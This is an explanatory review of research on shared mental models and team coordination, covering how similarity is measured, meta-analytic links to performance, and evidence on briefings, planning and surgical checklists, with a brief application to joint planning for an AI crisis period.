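# Shared mental models and team coordination in novel conditions: the research, and what it implies for joint planning on AI crises

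## What is a shared mental model, and how is it measured?

A shared mental model is knowledge of the task, equipment, team and situation that team members organize in similar or compatible ways. A team here means two or more people who hold different roles and depend on one another to reach a common goal. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, two psychologists who studied training for the US Navy, proposed the idea in 1990 to explain how members of expert military teams often coordinated their actions without talking about it. Other psychologists have since looked for shared mental models in aircraft crews, surgical teams, combat units, control rooms and emergency services, and have studied whether teams that have them work better.

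Much of a team's coordination is explicit, meaning that people talk, give orders, ask questions or plan aloud. Implicit coordination means adjusting to what teammates will need or do without discussing it or waiting to be asked. For example, a nurse coordinates implicitly by holding out the clamp before the surgeon asks for it. To do this, the nurse needs some basis for predicting what the surgeon will need.

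Cannon-Bowers and Salas took the idea of a mental model from the psychology of individuals. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, define one as an organized framework of knowledge that lets a person describe, explain and predict how a thing behaves. Suppose two firefighters see smoke pulsing in and out around a closed door. Both recognize a fire that is short of air because it has used up the oxygen in the room, and both predict that it will burst out if the door opens. Without speaking, they leave the door shut, each expecting the other to do the same, and the one nearer the hose brings it up.

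Theorists expect shared mental models to matter most when a team has no time to talk, because a team that can talk can find and settle its disagreements. They also expect shared models to matter when the task is new. This second claim is harder to support, because members must predict one another using knowledge they formed during other events, and that knowledge may not fit the new one.

### What the members need to know

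Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, proposed that a team is most likely to be effective if its members share four models. The equipment model covers the tools and technology. The task model covers procedures, strategies, outside conditions and what to do when those conditions change. The team interaction model covers who is responsible for what and how members interact. The team model covers the teammates' knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses. With these four models, the members of a fire crew might all know how the pump works, in what order to work through a burning house, that the officer outside decides when everyone leaves, and that the newest member uses up air quickly.

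In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) grouped the original four models into two for their study of 56 pairs of undergraduates flying combat missions in a computer simulation. Taskwork covers the equipment and the task, while teamwork covers the interaction and the teammates. Lim and Klein used the same two categories in their study of infantry soldiers, though they noted that nobody had yet tested whether the original four were the right ones. Some teams may also need a model of their customers.

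### What "shared" means

Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000) point out in *Measuring Team Knowledge* that "shared" can mean held in common, like a belief, or divided up, like a dessert. Team members' knowledge can be identical, partly overlapping, or different but compatible, so that each member's knowledge leads to expectations that fit the others'. Their example of compatible knowledge is a surgical team. The nurse cannot understand everything the surgeon knows and does not need to, but they must know some things in common, and the rest of the nurse's knowledge must fit with what the surgeon will do.

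Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas (1996), in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, use the example of a two-seat fighter aircraft to specify more exactly what teammates need to share. The pilot probably does not need to know in detail how the radar works, since that is the flight officer's job, but does need to know when the radar cannot supply a crucial piece of flight information, so as to pass it to the officer at the right moment. On this view, the two mainly need a shared understanding of what each needs from the other and when.

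Few researchers in the field think team members should ideally have identical knowledge. In an early review, *Team Mental Model: Construct or Metaphor?*, Klimoski and Mohammed (1994) described completely overlapping models as dysfunctional. Cooke and colleagues explain that jobs go to teams because they require more knowledge than one person can hold, so a team whose members all know the same things wastes most of its capacity. According to the reading list in UC San Diego's *Shared Mental Models*, Klimoski and Mohammed also preferred the name "team mental model", partly to exclude pairs. Later researchers use both that name and "shared mental model", and often study pairs.

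A shared mental model is easy to confuse with transactive memory, which is a division of knowledge among members in which each knows who knows what. A crew can have good transactive memory even if only one member understands the electrical system, as long as everyone knows whom to ask. The two ideas overlap, because knowing what one's teammates know is part of the team model that Cannon-Bowers and colleagues wanted members to share.

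Situation awareness is a grasp of what is going on at the moment. Stout and colleagues use the standard definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and projecting where they will be in the near future. It lasts only as long as the situation, whereas a mental model lasts for months or years and people bring it with them to the job. In December 1972 the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light, failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the Florida Everglades. They presumably had a good mental model of the autopilot but had lost track of what it was doing.

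Team cognition is the umbrella term for shared mental models and transactive memory. Researchers have used more than 50 terms for versions of it, according to a count cited by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017).

### From ratings to a network

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. Researchers have interviewed team members, watched them work and asked them to think aloud, but many of the studies that report a figure for "similarity" use ratings of concepts. Researchers first choose the concepts, usually with help from people who know the job. Each team member then rates, alone, how closely related each pair is. A computer program turns the ratings into a network, with concepts as points and close relations as links, and compares one member's network with another's.

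The number of pairs to judge grows quickly with the number of concepts, from 45 pairs for ten concepts to 91 for fourteen. Lim and Klein used fourteen statements about taskwork (for instance, that team members understand the battlefield situation) and fourteen about teamwork (that they trust each other), so each soldier in their study had to judge 182 pairs.

The usual program, Pathfinder, treats the ratings as distances. In the version that Lim and Klein describe, it keeps the direct link between two concepts only if no path through other concepts is shorter. This removes weak relations that follow from stronger ones. To compare two networks, the program divides the number of links they share by the number of distinct links in the two networks combined. The score runs from 0, for networks with no links in common, to 1, for identical networks.

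In this invented example of the whole procedure, a fire crew consists of an officer and a pump operator. They and an outside expert rate the six possible pairs of four concepts: water supply, ventilation (opening a building to let smoke out), search and exit route. Ratings run from 1 (closely related) to 7 (unrelated). The table gives the ratings and marks the links that remain.

| Pair of concepts | Officer | Pump operator | Expert |
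|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply and ventilation | 2 (link) | 2 (link) | 2 (link) |
| Water supply and search | 6 | 2 (link) | 6 |
| Water supply and exit route | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Ventilation and search | 2 (link) | 5 | 2 (link) |
| Ventilation and exit route | 6 | 7 | 3 (link) |
| Search and exit route | 1 (link) | 1 (link) | 2 (link) |

For example, the officer rated ventilation and exit route 6 apart, ventilation and search 2 apart, and search and exit route 1 apart. The path from ventilation to exit route through search is 3 long, shorter than the direct link of 6, so the direct link is removed. Checking every pair this way leaves the officer with three links, the pump operator with three and the expert with four.

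Similarity is how closely the members' mental models match one another. The officer's and the pump operator's networks have six links in total, counting shared links twice, and two links in common, so their similarity is 2 / (6 − 2) = 0.50. In a larger team, the researcher would calculate similarity for every pair of members and take the average.

Accuracy is how closely the members' models match a correct or expert model. The officer shares three links with the expert, which gives 3 / (7 − 3) = 0.75. The pump operator shares two, which gives 2 / (7 − 2) = 0.40. The team's accuracy is the average of those scores, about 0.58.

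Now suppose the pump operator persuades the officer to adopt the same ratings. Similarity rises from 0.50 to 1.00, but accuracy falls from 0.58 to 0.40. The crew now agree completely but understand the fire less well than before.

Scores in real teams are much lower than in this example. Lim and Klein measured 71 combat teams in the Singapore army, each of seven or eight soldiers, ten weeks after the teams had formed. Average similarity was 0.20 for both taskwork and teamwork, while the three army captains who served as experts scored 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork with one another. Scores also varied little between teams, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of only 0.04. A team with "high similarity" in such a study may share a quarter of its links, compared with a sixth for another team.

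A team's average can also hide large differences between pairs. Lim and Klein print the full scores for one team of eight. The average over its 28 pairs works out at 0.27, but the best-matched pair scored 0.53 and the worst 0.08, and one soldier scored no higher than 0.24 with any teammate.

### What a correlation is

To find out whether teams with more similar mental models perform better, researchers measure similarity and performance in many teams and calculate the correlation between them, a number from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that teams with more similar models tend to perform better, a negative one means that they tend to perform worse, and 0 means that there is no steady tendency either way. The tendency is more consistent the closer the correlation is to 1 or −1, where the two measures follow each other exactly.

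Another way to read the number is to take all the teams in the upper half on one measure and ask how many are also in the upper half on the other. With a correlation of 0, it would be five in ten, by chance alone. If both measures follow a bell-shaped curve, a correlation of 0.3 raises this to about six in ten, which is a real tendency with many exceptions. A correlation of 0.57 raises it to about seven in ten.

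The figure of 0.57 is the correlation between the similarity and the accuracy of taskwork models in Lim and Klein's study of soldiers. Teams whose members agreed more were usually also closer to the experts. This is partly because members who all closely match the experts must also match one another. But a team's members can also agree and all be wrong in the same way.

A correlation between how similarly team members think and how well the team performs does not show that one causes the other, since a good instructor might increase both. Lim and Klein adjusted their main analysis for battalion because their teams came from three battalions with different commanders, trainers and assessors. But instructors can also differ within a battalion, and only an experiment that changes what members know can establish causation.

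### How far to trust the measures

Different measures of how similar team members' mental models are can disagree, which suggests that they don't all capture the same thing. In *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, Resick, Murase and colleagues (2010) compared three measures in 56 four-person teams that governed a simulated city. Each member considered the same ten decisions, such as where to spend money. They rated how related each pair was, ranked all ten by priority, and rated the importance of each separately. Similarity in the networks built from the pair ratings correlated at 0.42 with similarity in the rankings and at 0.23 with similarity in the importance ratings. Similarity in the rankings and similarity in the importance ratings correlated at 0.02. Only the network scores were associated with how quickly teams changed their strategy after an earthquake hit the city.

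This makes the literature hard to combine, because two papers on "shared mental models" may have measured different things. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 23 studies and reached a similar conclusion about the methods. Measures of how knowledge was organized predicted how well members worked together, while measures of its content alone did not, though both kinds had some relation to the team's results. The evidence therefore favours network measures, but they also have weaknesses.

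One limitation of relatedness ratings is that they don't record why someone thinks two concepts are related. An officer who thinks ventilation helps a search and a pump operator who thinks it endangers the searchers would both rate the two as closely related, and the program would count them as agreeing. Lim and Klein acknowledge that their ratings leave out cause and effect. Small networks can also match by chance. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a pilot and a navigator whose networks overlap by 0.22, and calculate a 30 per cent probability of getting that score by chance.

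Scoring everyone against a single expert network also penalizes specialists, who know their own part of the job and are supposed to leave the rest to others. Cooke and colleagues suggest comparing each member with an expert in that member's role, and checking for gaps that nobody covers. In their invented example, a pilot gets four of ten test questions right and a navigator gets six. They give the same answer to six questions, but two of those answers are wrong. In total, both are wrong on four questions, and neither the agreement score nor the average mark reveals that gap.

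The hardest problem may be that researchers question team members one at a time. If a co-pilot knows of a threat ahead but keeps quiet out of deference to the captain, the crew's questionnaire scores will include knowledge that the crew never uses. Cooke and colleagues wanted methods that draw knowledge from the team as a whole. Scores from ratings are best read as a measure of the knowledge members could bring to a task, whether or not they would share it.

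### Why this bears on an AI crunch period

The "AI crunch period" means the months or years just before AI transforms society, when decisions would be urgent and conditions new. Theorists expect shared mental models to matter most in such circumstances. The parties would be the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, the safety researchers who study how such systems fail, and the government officials who would have to act if one did. Planning together beforehand might teach each party what the others will need and when, as a pilot learns what the flight officer will need. But these parties work for different organizations, some of which compete, while the pilot and flight officer share one aircraft and one mission.

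## How strongly do shared mental models predict team performance?

Teams whose members have more similar or more accurate mental models tend to perform better. The correlation is between 0.3 and 0.4 in the largest reviews. Researchers know much less about whether the shared models cause the better performance.

### Student pairs and infantry teams

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of students fly a series of simulated combat missions. They measured how similar each pair's mental models were, how well the pair worked together (its "team process", which here meant coordination, cooperation and communication) and how well it performed. Pairs with more similar models had better process, and pairs with better process performed better. This held for both taskwork and teamwork models.

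However, similarity had no statistically significant direct link to performance, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced a link as large as the one observed. Mathieu and colleagues concluded that similar models helped only by improving team process, including how well the two students coordinated. Statisticians call this pattern full mediation.

Mathieu and others published a similar laboratory study in 2005. According to Lim and Klein's summary, having similar taskwork models was associated with better team processes and performance, but having similar teamwork models alone was not. Teams did best when their teamwork models were both similar and close to those of experts.

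Lim and Klein tested whether such results hold outside the laboratory. The Singapore army had assigned new soldiers to teams at random and trained every team the same way. Three weeks after the soldiers rated the concepts, each of the 71 teams spent a day in the jungle on six tasks, such as laying an ambush or carrying injured comrades to a helicopter landing point. After each task, an assessor scored the team from 1 to 7 for efficiency and for quality. All four measures of the teams' mental models correlated positively with the average score.

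| Measure of the team's mental models | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Taskwork accuracy | 0.42 |
| Taskwork similarity | 0.29 |
| Teamwork accuracy | 0.23 |
| Teamwork similarity | 0.21 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so taskwork accuracy's correlation of 0.42 corresponds to about 18 per cent of the variation in performance. A team's battalion alone accounted for 29 per cent. After adjusting for battalion, Lim and Klein found that taskwork similarity and accuracy together explained a further 19 per cent, and both were significant. The two teamwork measures explained a further 10 per cent. Teamwork accuracy was significant, but teamwork similarity narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, even on a lenient test that looked only for a positive effect.

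Lim and Klein also expected agreement to help more in teams whose models were accurate, since members who agree on the wrong priorities will pursue them efficiently. They found no sign of this, but such an effect is hard to detect with 71 teams.

Taskwork models were also the better predictor in a later study of 422 air traffic controllers in 43 US Navy teams. Mathieu and colleagues found that teams whose members had similar taskwork models were more effective. Similar teamwork models did not predict effectiveness by themselves, but the combination of the two did.

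All these samples are small. With 71 teams, a correlation of 0.29 is compatible with a true value from about 0.06 to 0.49, and a correlation of 0.21 is compatible with zero. Researchers have to combine many studies to estimate the size of the effect.

### The pooled results

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) is a meta-analysis, which means it averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the larger ones. It combined 65 studies of 3,738 teams and found a correlation of 0.38 between performance and team cognition, which includes both shared mental models and transactive memory.

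The observed correlation was 0.33. The researchers raised it to correct for measurement error, which tends to hide part of any real relationship. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Reliability is a number from 0 to 1 for how consistently a measure gives the same result. If both measures had a reliability of 0.87, for example, 0.33 would become 0.38. The corrected figure estimates the correlation that perfect measures would show.

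A correlation of 0.38 is higher than earlier meta-analyses had found for other predictors of team performance: 0.29 for team process, 0.35 for a team's confidence in itself, and between 0.17 and 0.31 for cohesion (how attached members are to the team). But DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that the true correlation varies with the setting, lying between 0.17 and 0.59 in the middle 80 per cent of settings.

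Shared mental models correlated less strongly with team performance (0.32) than transactive memory did (0.44). The accuracy of the mental models (0.34) and their similarity across team members (0.30) predicted performance about equally well.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus then tested whether team cognition predicts performance beyond what process and cohesion predict. Process and cohesion together explained 11.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 per cent. On its own, team cognition would explain about 14 per cent (the square of 0.38), so process and cohesion already account for roughly half of what it explains. The comparison is indirect because it combines average correlations from three separate meta-analyses.

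The extra 6.8 points are hard to reconcile with the full mediation that Mathieu and colleagues found in their student pairs. If shared models helped only by improving process, they should add nothing once process is accounted for. One possible explanation is that most studies measure explicit coordination, such as planning aloud, and miss the implicit kind that shared models are supposed to make possible. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also note that studies define and measure process in very different ways. Another possible explanation is that shared models make good process more effective, whether or not they also improve process. *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships* found that, among teams planning a construction project on a computer, good process improved performance more in teams with similar teamwork models.

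In 2017, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues repeated the analysis under the same title with nearly twice as many studies. The overall result hardly changed, but the ranking of shared mental models and transactive memory as predictors of team performance reversed.

| | 2010 analysis | 2017 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with performance: all team cognition | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with performance: shared mental models | 0.32 | 0.39 |
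| Correlation with performance: transactive memory | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Variation explained by process and cohesion | 11.6% | 11.7% |
| Variation explained after adding team cognition | 18.4% | 16.7% |

The 2017 averages include the older studies, so the newer studies must have had very different results. If the 2017 analysis used the older results unchanged, the uncorrected correlations in the newer studies average about 0.37 for shared mental models, compared with 0.28 in the older studies, and about 0.17 for transactive memory, compared with 0.37.

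Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have changed. Members are now more specialized and more often work in different places, so they may need a common understanding of the task more than they used to. Later evidence counts against this, because *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) found a weaker link between team cognition and performance when members worked apart, and no stronger link in teams of specialists. Researchers also tend to measure transactive memory and shared mental models differently, usually with a questionnaire about the team for the first and often with ratings of concepts for the second. Until someone measures both in the same teams on a large scale, neither ranking deserves much confidence.

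Niler and colleagues again found an overall correlation of 0.35, in 107 studies of 7,778 teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus co-wrote all three meta-analyses, and the later two build on the studies in the first, so this result is not independent confirmation.

### Where the link is strongest

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that the correlation between shared mental models and performance was 0.52 in project teams, such as engineers designing a product, 0.40 in decision-making teams, such as managers setting a budget, and 0.25 in action teams. Action teams, such as surgical teams and combat units, carry out physical tasks together under time pressure. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted the highest correlation in action teams and the lowest in decision-making teams. That order would follow if shared mental models matter most when members cannot easily talk, as theorists expect.

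The figure for project teams comes from only three studies of 100 teams, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.81. There is more evidence for the gap between action and decision-making teams, which is based on 1,120 action teams and 679 decision-making teams.

The results for process did follow the theory. Similar and accurate models correlated at 0.33 with good process in action teams, but only at 0.15 in decision-making teams. Shared models may therefore help action teams coordinate, while the teams' results may depend more on other things, such as physical skill or what the enemy does. Researchers may also have scored performance differently for action teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had too few studies to separate these influences.

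Niler and colleagues tested a similar prediction and also found the opposite. Team cognition correlated with performance at 0.22 in teams whose members worked mostly at different times, and at 0.36 in teams whose members worked at the same time. They had expected shared understanding to matter more when members work at different times or in different places, because those members have fewer chances to talk. The 0.22 figure is based on only six results.

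Niler and colleagues suggest that shared documents and message logs may partly replace shared knowledge in dispersed teams. They also suggest that teams who work side by side more often do urgent work, such as flying or surgery, for which team cognition matters more. This second explanation fits poorly with the low correlation in action teams. These comparisons give little support to the idea that shared knowledge matters most when communication is hard. But they don't test it directly, because none of them varied how much the same team could talk.

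The correlation was 0.41 in teams that depended heavily on people outside the team, as teams from linked organizations do, and 0.32 in other teams. The difference was no longer significant once Niler and colleagues controlled for the kind of team cognition and how researchers had measured it. How long members had worked together made no consistent difference. The correlation was 0.31 for teams that had existed for hours, 0.38 for months, and 0.30 for years.

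### Cause and effect

None of these averages shows that shared mental models improve performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus say they did not address causation, and Niler and colleagues call its direction an open question. Success might produce shared models, because a crew whose methods work has reason to keep them, which gives every member time to learn them. A crew that keeps failing may keep changing its methods and arguing about them.

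The study of Singapore soldiers avoids part of this problem. Lim and Klein measured the mental models before the assessment, so the results cannot have shaped them. But the teams had already trained together for ten weeks, and success in training may have led some teams to agree and then do well again in the assessment. Random assignment stopped commanders from putting the best soldiers together, but some teams would still have got more capable soldiers by chance. Those soldiers may both learn the experts' view faster and perform better in the jungle.

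The correlation between shared mental models and performance was almost the same in experiments (0.31) as in other studies (0.32), but the experimental figure is not necessarily better evidence that the models improve performance. In an experiment on stress, for example, researchers randomly assign teams to be put under stress, not to have similar mental models. Experiments that change what members know provide better evidence, such as the one in which Marks and colleagues briefed some teams before unfamiliar missions. But a briefing may improve performance in some other way, such as by teaching each member to do the job better.

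Many of the studies used students, who typically worked in twos or threes for a few hours on a simple task. This does not seem to have inflated the results. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found a correlation of 0.32 between shared mental models and performance both in the laboratory and in the field.

How researchers score performance is a more serious concern. The correlation with shared mental models was 0.42 when people judged the team's performance, but only 0.26 when researchers used an objective measure, such as the number of targets destroyed. Judges who see members anticipating one another may give the team higher marks for that alone. Lim and Klein's assessors, for instance, gave the top mark for quality to a team that "takes pride in its work", which an assessor could easily infer from smooth teamwork. Objective scores, however, also depend on luck and other things a team cannot control,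 which would make the correlation too low. For a cautious estimate, 0.26 is a better choice than 0.32.

In some studies, members rate both how well they understand one another and how well the team performs. A cheerful team may rate both highly, which would inflate the correlation. In the studies that Niler and colleagues reviewed, team cognition correlated more strongly with performance when researchers used simple rating scales (0.35 to 0.50) than when they measured how members organized their knowledge (0.22 to 0.26). DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had found no such gap for shared mental models alone, so questionnaires on transactive memory may account for much of the gap in the later review.

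Journals may also publish positive results more readily than null ones. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus calculated that it would take 396 unpublished studies averaging a correlation of zero to lower their correlation of 0.38 to 0.05. That many are very unlikely to exist, but by the same formula, only 16 would lower it to 0.30. Unpublished studies therefore could not account for the whole relationship, though they could easily have made it look somewhat stronger than it is.

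### Is team cognition knowledge or interaction?

Some researchers think this approach looks for team cognition in the wrong place. Cooke, who had earlier called for measures that draw knowledge from the team as a whole, set out a rival theory with Gorman, Myers and Duran in *Interactive team cognition* (2013). They argue that team cognition is an activity rather than something a team has, that researchers should measure it at the level of the team rather than the individual, and that it cannot be separated from its context. On this view, when a crew diagnoses an engine fault, the team's thinking consists of the questions, answers and corrections its members exchange.

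The theories disagree most clearly about the role of communication in coordination. *An Integrative Perspective on Interpersonal Coordination in Interactive Team Sports* describes the usual theory of shared mental models, in which members who share enough knowledge no longer need overt interaction to coordinate. Cooke and Gorman regard the interaction itself as the team's thinking. A researcher who accepts their view would record who speaks to whom, and when, during a mission. A trainer would probably have the crew practise together before trying to make their knowledge more alike.

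Mathieu and colleagues' study of student pairs fits this view quite well, since similar knowledge had no significant link to performance after accounting for how the pairs worked together. The weak correlations for ratings of concepts also fit. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, who defend shared mental models, accept that interaction shapes what members know, and quote the team researchers Kozlowski and Ilgen: "Process begets structure, which in turn guides process." On this view, a crew's past conversations leave each member with knowledge that affects the next conversation. The meta-analyses support this to some extent, because team cognition still added 6.8 points in the 2010 analysis and 5.0 in the 2017 one after accounting for process and cohesion.

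That evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers transactive memory as well as shared mental models, and because a single score for "coordination" may miss most of the interaction that Cooke and Gorman mean. A fair test would involve recording a team's interaction in detail and then checking whether its members' earlier knowledge still helped predict the result.

More recent work tends to combine the two views. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on running ships from a distance, treats team mental models as one basis of team cognition but says researchers must also study how members share what they know. Other researchers now ask whether teammates realize that they think alike. According to *Sharing time and goals in dyads*, two people with similar mental models may not reliably act on them unless each knows that the other's is similar. For example,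 a firefighter who would leave a door shut still has to stop and ask if she is unsure whether her colleague would do the same.

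## Do briefings and planning beforehand prepare a team for surprises?

A briefing gives everyone on a team the same information at once, and each member can see that the others have heard it. Researchers can also test briefings by randomly choosing which teams get a good one. Briefings and planning seem to help teams deal with problems that somebody foresaw. There is much less evidence that they help with problems nobody foresaw, and the best of it comes from one experiment with students.

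### Tank platoons in new conditions

*Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation* (Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu, 2000) describes that experiment. The researchers divided 237 undergraduates into 79 teams of three, and each team fought as a tank platoon in a simple computer simulation. The researchers varied the leader's briefing, whether the team was trained in how to interact, and whether it fought in a routine or a new environment.

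In *Team leadership* (2001), Zaccaro explains that the better briefings gave the team "enriched" information about its task. In the theory behind these briefings, a leader picks out the signs that matter, says what the team should do on seeing each one, and explains why. For example, a platoon leader might say that dust behind a ridge probably means enemy tanks, and that the platoon should then close up because a lone tank cannot survive an ambush. Team-interaction training covers what each teammate does, what information each needs and how the jobs fit together.

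The briefings and the training both affected the students' mental models. Teams with the richer briefings developed more similar and more accurate models, and teams with better models communicated and performed better. Mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly in the new environment than in the routine one.

The field relies heavily on this last result. Theorists had long expected shared mental models to matter most in new conditions, but the large meta-analyses did not compare new conditions with routine ones. Marks and colleagues made that comparison by changing the conditions teams faced. Their result is plausible because a team in familiar conditions can repeat what it has practised, so its members may get by without understanding much. In new conditions, they have to work out what to do and guess what their teammates will do. If the result holds generally, preparing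 a team is worthwhile even when nobody can say what it will face.

However, this result is less secure than the rest of the experiment. Marks and colleagues assigned the briefings at random, so they have good evidence that briefings change mental models. But they could not control how good each team's models turned out to be. As with the soldiers in Singapore, ability could explain both good models and good performance. If ability matters more in an unfamiliar environment, that alone could make models look more important there. A stricter test would measure whether the briefings improved performance more in the new environment than in the familiar one.

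Differences between correlations are also hard to establish with so few teams. Suppose a researcher studies 40 teams in routine conditions and 40 in new ones. If mental models and performance correlate at 0.1 in the routine group, the correlation in the other group must exceed 0.5 for the difference to be statistically significant. A difference that is significant in a small sample usually overstates the true one.

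An earlier experiment with a similar simulation had more mixed results. LaJoie and Sterling (1999), in *A Review and Annotated Bibliography of the Literature*, describe how Minionis, Zaccaro and Perez gave three-person tank teams either a lot of information about one another's roles or very little. Some teams faced a weak enemy and others a strong one. Teams given more information had more similar mental models. Teams with more similar models did better at tasks that required coordination, but they did not do better overall, and the similarity did not protect them from the effects of a strong enemy. It made no difference whether members received the information alone or together, which suggests that the content of a briefing may matter more than receiving it as a group.

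A student simulation leaves out much of what makes a real surprise difficult. The students had no history together, and their mistakes had no lasting consequences for them. LaJoie and Sterling think such teams are closer to "small groups", which often lack a common goal or settled roles. The novelty was also limited, because the new environment in the tank game still had tanks, enemies and the same rules, so most of what the students had learned still applied. The researchers also knew what was coming and could make sure the better briefing was a good one, whereas a real leader who misjudges the situation will pass the mistake on to everyone.

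### Planning and offering information

In planning, unlike in a briefing, team members work out together what they will do. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1999), in *Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance*, studied pairs flying a mission in the computer game Gunship. Observers rated how well each pair planned beforehand, and the researchers compared the third that planned best with the third that planned worst. Each mission had two quiet stretches followed by two busy ones.

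The good planners had more similar mental models. In the busy stretches, they also made fewer errors and more often offered each other information before being asked. Pairs who volunteered more information made fewer errors when busy. The likely explanation, according to Sterling and Lickteig's *Command and Control Planning and Teamwork* (2000), is that people who plan together discuss what may happen, what each will do and what information each will need.

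Hoeft (2006), in *Investigating The Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination In Teams*, points out that the researchers found no significant relation between how similar a pair's models were and how much information the partners volunteered. The study therefore doesn't establish that planning reduced errors by creating shared models that helped partners anticipate each other's needs. Planning may have worked more directly. If a pilot says during planning that she will need the fuel figure before the second turn, her partner only has to remember to supply it. A similarity score based on ratings of general concepts might not reflect that.

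The pairs also chose how carefully to plan, so the good planners may have been more capable or more motivated. The same is true of the other studies that link planning to teamwork. LaJoie and Sterling summarize a study of 67 members of US special operations aircrews, in which crews that planned better before a simulated mission also coordinated better. Zhou (2017), in *Planning and Team Shared Mental Models as Predictors of Team Collaborative Processes*, found that teams that planned better in a firefighting simulation had more similar taskwork models. Those teams also performed better, and their members helped one another more.

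A team's belief that it is well prepared is weak evidence of good preparation. Sterling and Lickteig studied an Army staff of 14 officers and sergeants, who ran six simulated missions in four groups. The groups' ratings of their own planning agreed with observers' ratings of their teamwork between 71 and 86 per cent of the time, where chance would give about half. But one group rated its planning highest of the four, at 4.3 out of 5, while observers rated its teamwork between 2.2 and 2.9 out of 7. Its members were less experienced than the commanders in two of the other groups, and may not have known what good planning looked like.

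### Planning ahead and replanning

"Planning" covers several activities, and not all of them help with surprises. DeChurch and Haas, in *Examining team planning through an episodic lens* (2008), distinguish three. Before starting work, a team can do deliberate planning, which sets the main course of action, and contingency planning, which sets out backup plans. Reactive adjustment means changing the plan once the work is under way. In a scavenger hunt, a team plans deliberately when it decides to begin at the library and work south. It plans for contingencies when it agrees to try the bookshop if the library is closed. It adjusts reactively when, with ten minutes left, it gives up on the distant items and collects the near ones.

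DeChurch and Haas ran such a hunt with 38 teams and told some of them, chosen at random, to plan first. Reactive adjustment was most strongly related to how well a team did, followed by contingency planning and then deliberate planning. But the instruction to plan increased only deliberate planning, in which teams work out what they will do if all goes well.

Timing may explain part of that ranking. Teams adjust during the hunt, so adjustment is closer in time to the result than anything they did beforehand, and a good main plan may make later adjustment easy. The experiment also used few teams and a game with no serious consequences. Still, teams did not make backup plans when given a general request to plan, which is a practical reason to ask for them explicitly.

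Fisher (2014), in *Distinguishing Between Taskwork and Teamwork Planning in Teams*, separates planning for taskwork from planning for teamwork. *Team Planning* lists four activities: exploring the situation, setting a strategy, working out details, and forecasting how the plan might turn out. Forecasting is the most obviously relevant to surprises, because a team has to imagine its plan failing before it can prepare for failure. The value of written plans is less certain. Mathieu and Schulze (2006), in *The influence of team knowledge and formal plans*, followed 29 student teams through four rounds of a business simulation and found only mixed support for their theory of how formal plans and knowledge help.

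### Crisis checklists in operating rooms

Operating rooms offer evidence from trained professionals. Massive haemorrhage and cardiac arrest during surgery are common in a large hospital but rare for any one doctor or nurse, so a team may have little experience of them. Experts plan for these emergencies long beforehand by writing crisis checklists, which give the steps for each one. The team reads the checklist during the emergency.

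In 2013, Arriaga and colleagues tested these checklists with 17 operating-room teams from three institutions, who worked through 106 simulated crises. The teams consisted of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, with a participant playing the surgeon (Medical Xpress, 2013). Each team had checklists for half of its crises, chosen at random, and relied on memory for the rest. Teams missed 23 per cent of the lifesaving steps when working from memory and 6 per cent with a checklist. Every team did better with the checklists.

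Other simulations have found similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* (2023) cites one on a surgical ward, in which teams with a checklist or similar aid omitted 10 per cent of critical steps, compared with 33 per cent for teams without one. In another, set in intensive care, teams with a checklist completed nine key items, while teams without one completed seven. Researchers rely on simulation because real crises are too rare and unpredictable to study easily.

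These results are impressive, but they concern emergencies that medicine already understands. The checklist helps because someone has already worked out what to do about a haemorrhage. Since that knowledge is on the page, the checklist can help without giving the team a shared mental model. If no checklist covers the emergency, or the team misidentifies the emergency, using one may do harm. *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* (2022) warns that choosing the wrong checklist can affect the whole team's performance.

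### Briefings and routine checklists in real surgery

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, trained its surgical staff to hold briefings and debriefings and to use checklists. Neily and colleagues compared hospitals that had completed the training with others that had not. Deaths after surgery fell in both groups, but *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* (2022) reports that the fall was about 49 per cent larger in the trained hospitals, with a plausible range from 10 to 107 per cent. Each further three months of the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. The hospitals were not randomly assigned to train first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

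The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has a more modest purpose than a crisis checklist. Staff use it at every operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the procedure. *Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany* reports that in the first large study, of eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after the hospitals introduced the checklist.

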